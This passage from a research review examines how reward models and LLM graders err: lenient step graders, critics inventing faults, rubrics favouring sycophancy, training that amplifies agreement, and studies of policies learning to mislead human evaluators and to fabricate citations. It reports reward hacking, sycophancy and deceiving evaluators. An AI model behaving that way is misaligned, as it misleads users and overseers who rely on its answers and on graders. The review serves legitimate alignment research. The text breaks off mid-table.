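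The reward models in both preference studies are old and small. The RewardBench 2 results show that newer ones are far better at rejecting off-topic answers, so it seems that better training can mostly stop reward models from ignoring the prompt. It is less clear whether better training can solve the problem of missing facts.

### Would a larger reward model know enough?

A larger pretrained model stores more facts, so fewer questions should be unfamiliar to it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open language models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. The models failed to produce 67–93% of the facts, depending on the model and language, and larger models in the same family still missed most of them.

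The models also tended to miss the same facts. For any two models, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one did not know were unknown to both. Replacing a reward model with one from another developer would therefore leave most of these gaps. The researchers chose facts that appear rarely in training data, so the figures don't describe everyday questions. They also tested language models answering questions instead of reward models scoring answers.

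The facts that the models did know overlapped far less. This matters for the conservative recipe because one model's samples can easily contain true claims that another model cannot recognise. Those examples should train a reward model to trust unfamiliar claims.

LLM judges show the same limit when they lack a source document rather than knowledge of a fact. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for claims that a source text did not support. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judges, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for the missing text.

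One of their examples shows how such an error can go undetected. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100–300 per square foot. The answer sounds careful, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. Even a more capable judge could not have known the answer was wrong without seeing the passages.

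This example suggests that judges that lack information give too much credit more often than too little. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, which found that LLM judges without a reference answer tend to over-credit wrong answers. In the blind-guess account, whether a judge gives too much or too little credit depends on its training data. Most training answers from good chatbots are right, which would raise scores for unfamiliar claims.

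### The conservative recipe on larger models

The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Baidu, sampled answers from a base model, checked their claims against Wikipedia, and trained a reward model on the results to predict whether a claim was true. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

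The team tried this truthfulness reward without the other factual rewards on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a benchmark of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. But the answers became much less complete. The average completeness score, which gives full marks for 32 supported facts, fell from 0.661 to 0.369, equivalent to a drop from about 21 facts to 12.

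The earlier study found no such loss of true facts, and the difference may come from how the rewards were calculated. In the biography experiment, each true fact added two points, so leaving one out lowered the total. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of all the claims in an answer, and a policy can raise an average by dropping every claim that scores below it, including many true ones. When they also rewarded the policy for covering a checklist of verified facts, the answers were about as complete as the base model's, and 55.2% of the claims were supported.

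These results suggest that a reward model trained on its own base model's claims can still be useful at larger sizes. They don't test the explanation, because the study has no matching reward model trained on another model's claims.

### Can the score show its own uncertainty?

Blind guesses would do less harm if a developer could recognise them. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the gap between the scores gives the probability that one is preferred to the other. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, for example 80% of the time on pairs where it predicts 80%. A calibrated model that lacked the facts and had no other useful cue would give the two answers nearly equal scores.

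LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words in summaries and found that the reward model's calibration was worst when only a few words were changed. With a few changes, its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With many changes, its confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text. A false but fluent claim about an obscure person is probably closer to the slightly changed summaries, since its wording looks normal. This is an extrapolation, because the test changed the wording and did not vary how familiar the facts were.

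A reward model can also estimate its uncertainty separately from its score. A common method is to train several small scoring networks on top of one language model. The average of their scores is the reward, and the spread is the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four ways to estimate uncertainty on base models with up to 32 billion parameters, and none was best throughout. In the calibration tests, on models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities differed from actual results by less than 10 percentage points on average.

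Larger models did not reliably improve the results. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to overconfidence, although in their calibration charts the smaller models were also slightly overconfident whenever their confidence was fairly high. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model helped more than increasing model size.

The tests used RewardBench, a general set of preferred and rejected answers, and did not separate out questions on which the base model lacked the facts. The blind-guess account suggests the method could fail on those questions. If several scoring networks learn from the same unfamiliar examples, they may all learn the same guess. Their scores would then agree closely, and the method would report low uncertainty about a claim that none of them could judge.

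### What the word "hallucinate" adds

Researchers usually use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare these statements to a student's guesses in an exam, and argue that training and tests reward models for guessing over admitting uncertainty. A standard reward model doesn't even have the option to abstain, because it must give a score to every response it judges.

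Reward models make errors outside their training data, for example on translated summaries, garbled words and new kinds of maths problem. Reward hallucination is a narrower kind of error. A request for another biography looks just like the thousands in the training set, and is unfamiliar only because the pretrained model never learned about that person. Collecting more biographies would not help if the labels still trained the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly.

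If reward models hallucinate, their errors should also have a predictable direction. An error outside the training data could go either way, but a blind guess should move towards the label that unfamiliar training examples usually have, and changing those labels should move it back. The controlled test with Llama 2 found both effects.

The word "hallucinate" is misleading if it implies that every unfounded score is badly wrong. A score of 0.7 for claims that turn out true 70% of the time is a fair estimate, even though the reward model can't tell which of them are true. A wrong ranking alone doesn't show hallucination either, since a reward model may encode the fact and still score the longer or more agreeable answer higher. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to question the base model separately to find out which facts it has learned.

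## Do graders that check each step or write out their reasons make the same mistakes?

Process reward models grade every step, and some LLM judges write a critique or apply a rubric. Both examine an answer more closely than a standard reward model does, which seems to catch some errors that the standard model misses. But most of the step graders in the main published comparison still accept a large share of wrong steps. A grader that writes out its reasons can also reach the right verdict by citing a fault that isn't there.

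Preference labels can't be the whole cause of these mistakes. Process reward models learn from labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect, not from which steps people preferred. Many LLM judges are general language models that have only been prompted, not trained, to grade. Those models have usually had some preference training, so preference labels may still influence their grading.

### Why step labels teach leniency

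In the PRM800K training set, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution incorrect. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, only about 15% of six-step solutions would have no mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues add that correct examples are easier to collect.

The usual training method treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. If q is the predicted probability that a step is correct, the loss is

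−log q for a correct step, and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one.

When the network can't detect anything useful about a step, its best guess at the probability that the step is correct is the overall share of correct steps, q, which was 0.731 in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. With a cut-off at 50%, the network accepts every such step.

The imbalance also matters when the grader has some evidence. Before it processes a step, the odds that the step is correct are 73.1 to 26.9, or about 2.7 to 1. Suppose the step skips a line of working, and such gaps are twice as common in wrong steps as in correct ones. That halves the odds to about 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance of being correct, so the grader still accepts the step. A grader trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps would put the chance at 33% and reject it.

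Accepting doubtful steps is the best the lenient grader can do if the solutions it later marks have the same mix of right and wrong steps as its training data, and if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Neither condition is safe to assume in practice. Harder problems tend to produce more wrong steps, and accepting a wrong step usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it limits what best-of-N selection can achieve.

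The direction of the bias also depends on what people label. A network trained to judge whole PRM800K solutions instead of steps would learn to give a solution a 14% chance of being correct when it can't tell, and would probably be too strict.

Some of the leniency may come from errors in the labels. Human annotators marked the steps in PRM800K, and when they miss a plausible error, they label the step correct. So correctness labels partly share the weakness that Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers, who missed most of the mistakes in confident prose.

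A result from Agrawal and colleagues suggests that imbalance isn't the only cause. They gave Qwen-PRM-7B, an open step grader, further training on a balanced set of matched pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect step. With the ordinary loss, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell only from 69% to 67%. The researchers also blame this loss for judging each step in isolation, and a loss that compares the two steps directly worked better.

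The test isn't decisive, though. Most of the pairs were made with a shortcut that took a later step from the same solution, placed it too early, and labelled it "incorrect". A grader could learn to reject those steps without getting better at spotting algebra mistakes. The grader had also finished its main training by then, and a short correction may not undo what it learned there.

### Four lenient graders and a strict one

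The same paper compares five graders on PRMBench, a test of judging single steps in worked solutions. The last column below is balanced accuracy, the average of the two columns before it. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Grader | How it judges a step | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | Gives a score | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
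| Qwen-PRM-7B | Gives a score | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Writes out a check | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | General model with a prompt | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | Writes out a check | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |

Four of the five step graders accept correct steps much more reliably than they reject wrong ones. GenPRM-7B does the reverse, so leniency is common among step graders but not inevitable.

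However, GenPRM-7B and Qwen-PRM-7B have almost the same balanced accuracy, so they are about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones. The main difference is that GenPRM-7B is stricter about which steps it accepts. Based on the paper's precision figures, roughly 86% of the test steps are correct. Out of 1,000 steps, GenPRM-7B would therefore reject about 103 of the 140 wrong ones and about 411 of the 860 correct ones, so four in five of its rejections would be mistaken. Qwen-PRM-7B would reject only about 40 correct steps but would accept 97 wrong ones.

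On that mix of steps, Qwen-PRM-7B is right about 86% of the time and GenPRM-7B about 55%. But a program that accepted every step would also be right 86% of the time. A developer who chose a grader by accuracy alone would pick the lenient Qwen-PRM-7B and might not notice that it did no better than having no grader.

The three graders that write out their reasons accept between 26% and 49% of wrong steps, while the two that only give scores accept 69% and 79%. ThinkPRM-7B and GPT-4o also have the best balanced accuracy. One reason may be that writing gives a grader room to do the calculation before judging the step.

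Five graders are too few to be sure how much the grading method matters, because they also differ in their training data and base models, and GPT-4o is probably much larger than the rest. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so current graders may do better or worse. The graders that wrote out their checks still missed many plausible errors.

An imbalance in step labels probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted 42% of the wrong steps, since it is a general model prompted to grade. LLM judges also over-credit wrong answers when they have no reference answer, and they favour flattering replies more than people do. It isn't clear whether these tendencies have a common cause.

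### Right verdicts for invented reasons

A written critique can be wrong even when its verdict is right. One answer to the hiker divides 2,400 by 300, gets 6, and concludes that water boils at 94 °C. A grader might write, "Incorrect. Water boils at 100 °C at every altitude." The verdict is right, so a test that checks only verdicts would count this as a success, even though the reason given is false and the grader missed the division error.

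Training can encourage a critic to invent faults. Suppose a developer rewards the critic for matching an expert's verdict and ignores its reasons. Any complaint about a flawed solution then earns the full reward if it ends in "incorrect", while an invented complaint about a sound solution leads to the wrong verdict and loses the reward. So training discourages invented faults only in sound work. A critic that has learned to recognise bad solutions by a superficial sign, such as untidy notation, can earn the reward with whatever complaint is easiest to produce.

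DeepSeek met a version of this problem when it trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a second check, called meta-verification, which examines the verifier's criticisms as well as its verdict. Its stated purpose is "to largely reduce hallucinated issues", meaning faults the verifier reports that aren't in the proof.

DeepSeek uses the criticisms for more than scoring. It trains the model to find and fix problems in its own proofs before giving a final version, so an invented fault could lead the model to rewrite a sound step. DeepSeek also has the verifier label harder proofs without human annotators, and uses those labels to improve the verifier. Without the second check, the verifier might keep inventing faults from one round to the next.

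*ScalePRM* (2025), which trains process reward models without known right answers, uses a similar check. It prompts a language model to review another model's step-by-step verification of a solution. The reviewer has a separate category for correct labels with incorrect or incomplete explanations. It must also look for errors in the steps that the verifier approved and try a different method of solving the problem.

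These checks are probably better at removing invented faults than at finding missed ones. To check a complaint such as "line 4 divides by zero", the reviewer only has to look at line 4. If a critique lists no faults, the reviewer has to search the whole solution again and may miss the same plausible error. The reviewer is also a language model, with many of the same gaps in its knowledge as the grader. A second check may therefore help an overly strict grader more than a lenient one.

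It is hard to say how common invented faults are. GenPRM-7B rejected 48% of correct steps, and any fault found in a correct step can't be real, so this grader must often invent faults. That figure doesn't show how often it rejects flawed steps for the wrong reasons. To measure that, researchers would have to mark where the true error is in each flawed solution and count how often the critique found it.

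If a developer uses only the verdict, an invented reason does no harm on that answer. But a grader that gets the right verdict from a superficial sign will fail when the sign is missing, as it is in an error that reads well.

### Rubrics that ask for agreement

Developers often give an LLM judge a written rubric so that it grades consistently. Whoever writes the rubric, rather than the raters, then decides what to reward. In a separate part of the Meta study that audited preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an innocent-looking rubric can favour sycophancy.

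They began with 3,602 values drawn from a catalogue of real conversations between people and AI systems. They picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Then they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

Some of the resulting rubrics explicitly favoured agreement. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge that scores 108 °C above 92 °C under the social harmony rubric is grading as instructed, so the error comes from the rubric.

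For each value, the researchers also prepared a rubric that prioritised its opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps on each of the 40 rubrics. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Finally, they gave each trained model 3,328 test messages and measured how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader in this test did not see the training rubrics.

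| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

Models trained on the value rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite rubrics. About two thirds of this gap came from the value rubrics raising agreement above the neutral level, and the rest came from the opposite rubrics lowering it. The value rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

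These effects are small, considering that the researchers chose the values to produce them. With the neutral rubric, the model already agreed inappropriately on 38% of the messages, so the wording of the rubrics accounts for little of its sycophancy. But the gap was still growing when training stopped, having risen from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Longer training might have widened it further, though we can't tell from one small model where it would have levelled off.

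The researchers repeated the test with 20 values chosen at random, and the gaps went in both directions. Rubrics therefore don't favour agreement in general. The effect depends on how each rubric defines its value. For example, a rubric could equally define supportiveness as helping people avoid a serious mistake rather than validating their views.

Bias in a rubric should be easier to find than bias in preference labels, because a reader can see the line about avoiding corrections and delete it, whereas no single label looks suspicious. Less blatant wording may be harder to catch. The judge's rubric for user-centricity rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which is reasonable when someone asks about their feelings but not when they ask about their symptoms.

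### Work that is hard to check

In maths, a grader can at least check a step by doing the calculation. Many tasks have no such check, and developers would like language models to judge those too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in reply to a question about an unsolved problem. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The first scores were almost useless as a standard, because other researchers agreed with the preferences implied by those scores only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least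 two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on an estimated 77% of them. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, none of them clearly different from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The team tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%.

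Two other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and it improved similarly when it scored one proposal at a time. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These figures imply it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

Baig and colleagues have a likely explanation for that poor result. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the rubric told them not to focus on this. It was the main reason in 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for other pairs. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points, but that is only about three pairs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

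This mistake resembles the shortcuts that reward models learn. It is easy to check whether a proposal answers the question, but judging whether the research would work requires knowing the field well. The grader relied on the easier cue even though it wrote out its reasoning and was given an explicit warning.

Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models whose probabilities changed more tended to score lower. Pan and colleagues list this position bias among the known weaknesses of LLM judges, along with a preference for their own writing. That preference can't explain much here, because the same model wrote every proposal.

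The researchers also showed the models examples of the experts' preferences, which helped some models but not others. In their justifications, the models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. The objection seems fair. It also means that the 77% measures how far experts agree after a fairly quick look, not how often they are right. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could in principle have had better judgement.

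Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this one. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A larger benchmark would help to separate bias from luck. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Those reviewers had read the finished papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that aren't in the proposals.

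Models that judge research proposals poorly can still be good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments, see the results and plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the experts and needed less than half as much computing for its experiments to reach the same score. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one important difference is that a model running experiments finds out when a plausible idea fails, while a model grading proposals has only the text to judge by.

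## What happens to a model that is trained or selected with such a reward?

A reward model's errors start to affect users when a developer trains a policy on its scores or uses them to choose among answers, because both methods make high-scoring answers more common. A policy should therefore become more sycophantic where agreeing with a false belief scores higher than correcting it, and less so where the correction scores higher. Experiments have found both increases and decreases in sycophancy. They also suggest that much of the sycophancy in finished chatbots is present before preference training begins.

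### Training multiplies the odds

Suppose a policy answers the hiker's question about boiling water with "108 °C" 30% of the time and "92 °C" 70% of the time. The reward model scores 108 °C higher by 0.41, the gap an ideal learner would infer if raters preferred that answer 60% of the time. The best policy under the training objective gives each answer its original probability times e^(β × reward), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The odds of the agreeable answer, 108 °C, therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.41β).

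| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.8 | 77% |
| 10 | 60 | 96% |

At a pressure of 5, the policy agrees with the hiker more often than the raters did. The raters were split 60 to 40, but the reward model turns that split into a fixed gap in reward, and stronger training keeps multiplying the odds of agreement.

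Real agreeing answers don't all have the same score, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward).

The covariance and the average are both computed over the answers that the starting policy would write. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average weight, e^(β × reward), than the others. When β is small, the weight is close to 1 + β × reward, so the direction of change depends only on the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of the others.

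The theorem describes an ideal policy that can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to agree more on one topic may also make it agree more on another.

### Why a policy that is sure of its answer barely moves

The change in the agreement rate also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that agreed before training. It is 0.21 when p is 30% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. With the same gap of 0.41 and a pressure of 1, a policy that starts at 1% agreement rises only to 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when a policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks.

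That is true under mild pressure, but the odds still grow by the same factor as before, so confidence only delays the effect. The 1% rises to 7% at a pressure of 5 and to 38% at a pressure of 10.

The relevant confidence is also the one the policy has after reading the user's opinion. A model may give the right boiling point every time when nobody suggests an answer, but waver when the hiker suggests a wrong one. Its starting rate of agreement is then well above zero, and the reward can amplify it.

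### A few high-scoring answers can reverse the direction

The average scores don't always predict what strong training will do, because the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0, and a few score much higher.

Suppose 5% of the corrections score 3. Corrections then average only 0.15, so the tilt clearly favours agreement. A policy that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 37% of the time at a pressure of 1, but only 13% of the time at a pressure of 2, because the few excellent corrections then outweigh everything else.

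A reward model that usually prefers corrections might still give very high scores to a few unusually persuasive falsehoods, and strong training would make those falsehoods common. A developer who measured the reward model's overall preference on a few dozen answers might never see one of them.

### Picking the best of N answers

Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for best-of-N selection that is exact if no two answers have the same score. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

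Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so a score gap of 0.001 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.41. If 108 °C always scores higher than 92 °C, best-of-N returns 108 °C whenever the policy writes it at least once in N tries. For the policy that agrees 30% of the time, the chance of this is 76% with four answers and 99.7% with 16. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, so best-of-N picks the agreeing answer less often than this.

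Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt predicts how selection affects sycophancy. They sorted prompts by whether agreeing answers or corrections had the higher average score, using answers that one model had written under instructions to agree or to correct. Then they had a different model, based on Llama 3, answer the same prompts normally, and used the reward model to pick the best of N answers to each prompt. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the others.

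This result is partly built in, since the same reward model did the sorting and the selecting. But it does show that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The tilt favoured agreement on only 30–40% of prompts, so selection could make a policy less sycophantic on average but more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

The team also found that a Llama model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Both versions were existing open-source models, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the reward model used for selection.

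### The ceiling for a pass-or-fail grader

Agrawal and colleagues derived a ceiling on best-of-N accuracy for a grader that can only accept or reject answers and never rejects a right one. The ceiling is p / (p + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of right answers and α is the false-positive rate.

The grader can't rank the answers it accepts, so selecting one amounts to picking at random. Suppose 20 of 100 answers to a hard problem are right. With a false-positive rate of 0.69, the grader accepts those 20 and about 55 of the 80 wrong ones, so a random pick is right at most about 27% of the time. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.47 raises that limit to about 35%.

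Sampling more answers soon stops improving accuracy. With the higher false-positive rate, accuracy is 20% with one answer, 25% with two and 26.5% with four, and it never exceeds 26.6% however many answers are sampled.

The two rates are for single steps, and come from an open process reward model, Qwen-PRM-7B, before and after Agrawal and colleagues retrained it. If a wrong solution contained two wrong steps and the grader judged them independently, it would accept both only about 48% of the time at the higher rate. The ceiling for whole solutions could therefore be higher than 27%.

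False negatives only slow selection down if the grader makes no other mistakes. When it makes both kinds, they lower the ceiling too, because fewer of the accepted answers are right. The limit becomes

p(1 − γ) / (p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)α),

where γ is the false-negative rate. If the published step rates applied to whole answers, lenient Qwen-PRM-7B would reach about 26% on the same problem. GenPRM-7B, the strict grader that rejects nearly half of correct steps, would reach about 33%. The two are about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, so for this purpose strictness is an advantage.

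The ceiling doesn't apply to guided decoding, in which the grader helps choose each step while the policy is still writing. False positives may do more harm there, because a wrong step that the grader accepts early can cause errors in every step after it.

### With graded scores, more samples can make things worse

A standard reward model ranks all the answers, so it sets no fixed ceiling on accuracy. If the very highest scores go to right answers, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of sampled answers (N) grows. If they go to wrong answers, accuracy eventually approaches zero, even if the reward model ranks most pairs correctly.

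Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, 79% are ordinary mistakes that score lower than the right answers, and 1% are polished mistakes that score higher than both. Best-of-N then returns a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no polished mistakes.

| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 37% |
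| 500 | Under 1% |

A developer who tested this reward model with ten samples would think it worked very well. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk because it also moves the policy towards the highest scores. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is partly meant to limit this risk.

### Selection and training with Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues tried both methods with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

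- answer sycophancy, where a user's stated belief changes the accuracy of the policy's answers
- feedback sycophancy, where the policy praises an argument more if the user likes it
- mimicry, where the policy discusses a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user got the name wrong.

The best-of-N experiment used 32 answers to each prompt, sampled from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry, so on these prompts the reward model must have given better answers higher scores more often than not.

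Feedback sycophancy and mimicry both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, although mimicry had decreased when the same reward model was used for selection.

Sharma and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The two tests began with different policies, and training used its own mixture of prompts, presumably few of them about misattributed poems. A habit that scored well on those prompts, such as accepting the user's assumptions, might have carried over to the poems. Best-of-N can't cause this because it never changes the policy.

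A harder test used the 266 misconceptions from their study of human raters. The team told the policy to argue for each misconception, sampled 4,096 answers and used the reward model to choose one. A few of the answers refuted the misconception despite the instruction. A grader that always preferred the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the samples was truthful. The real reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75%, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions it picked a false answer when a truthful one was available.

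That bad result occurred under unusual conditions, since hardly any developer would sample thousands of answers from a policy instructed to mislead. Selection also reduced sycophancy overall in this test, though by much less than it could have.

### Does training make errors more convincing to people?

A policy might exploit a reward model with answers that would not fool anyone. Answers that also fool people are more worrying. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a policy's answers before and after training.

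In one task, Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model on programs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate people who check code with a few simple cases.

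Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading task. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task.

| Task and reward | Change in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
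|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options.

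The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the policy sometimes defended option A but ended up supporting option B, which gave the error away. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. Its programs were also harder to read and tended to pass whatever tests the evaluators wrote. One program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so the evaluators' errors weren't due to carelessness.

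### The dispute over that experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that, in the reading task, the policy saw only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument.

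Under those conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer. Training could only improve how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their policies gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall in the original set-up must therefore have been partly due to the older model or the lack of written reasoning.

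Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

The reply describes a real problem, since a reward model often has to judge claims without the facts. This experiment shows what a policy learns when neither it nor the grader can tell what is true. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages. The experiment is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people when the facts are available.

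The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before when it is wrong, and nobody has checked whether it is.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. But the reward in that task was a pair of automatic tests, so the result is evidence about weak checks in general, not about reward models trained on preferences.

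### Fake citations

References can also make an answer look well supported, and a grader who doesn't look them up can't tell real ones from invented ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training encourages models to invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and the rest had no correct citation because the work didn't exist. The twelve open models came from three families, each at four stages: the pretrained base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training and the final release. Each model answered every question under four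 different prompts, which gave 43,200 answers.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% of answers to 56.7% for the rarely cited works, but it rose about as steeply for the well-known ones. This contradicted the main prediction, which was that fabrication would rise most steeply for the rarely cited works, because a model is unlikely to remember the reference but an honest answer still exists. When Naboulsi added three more models, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for the well-known works.

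The clearest result came from changing the prompt. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
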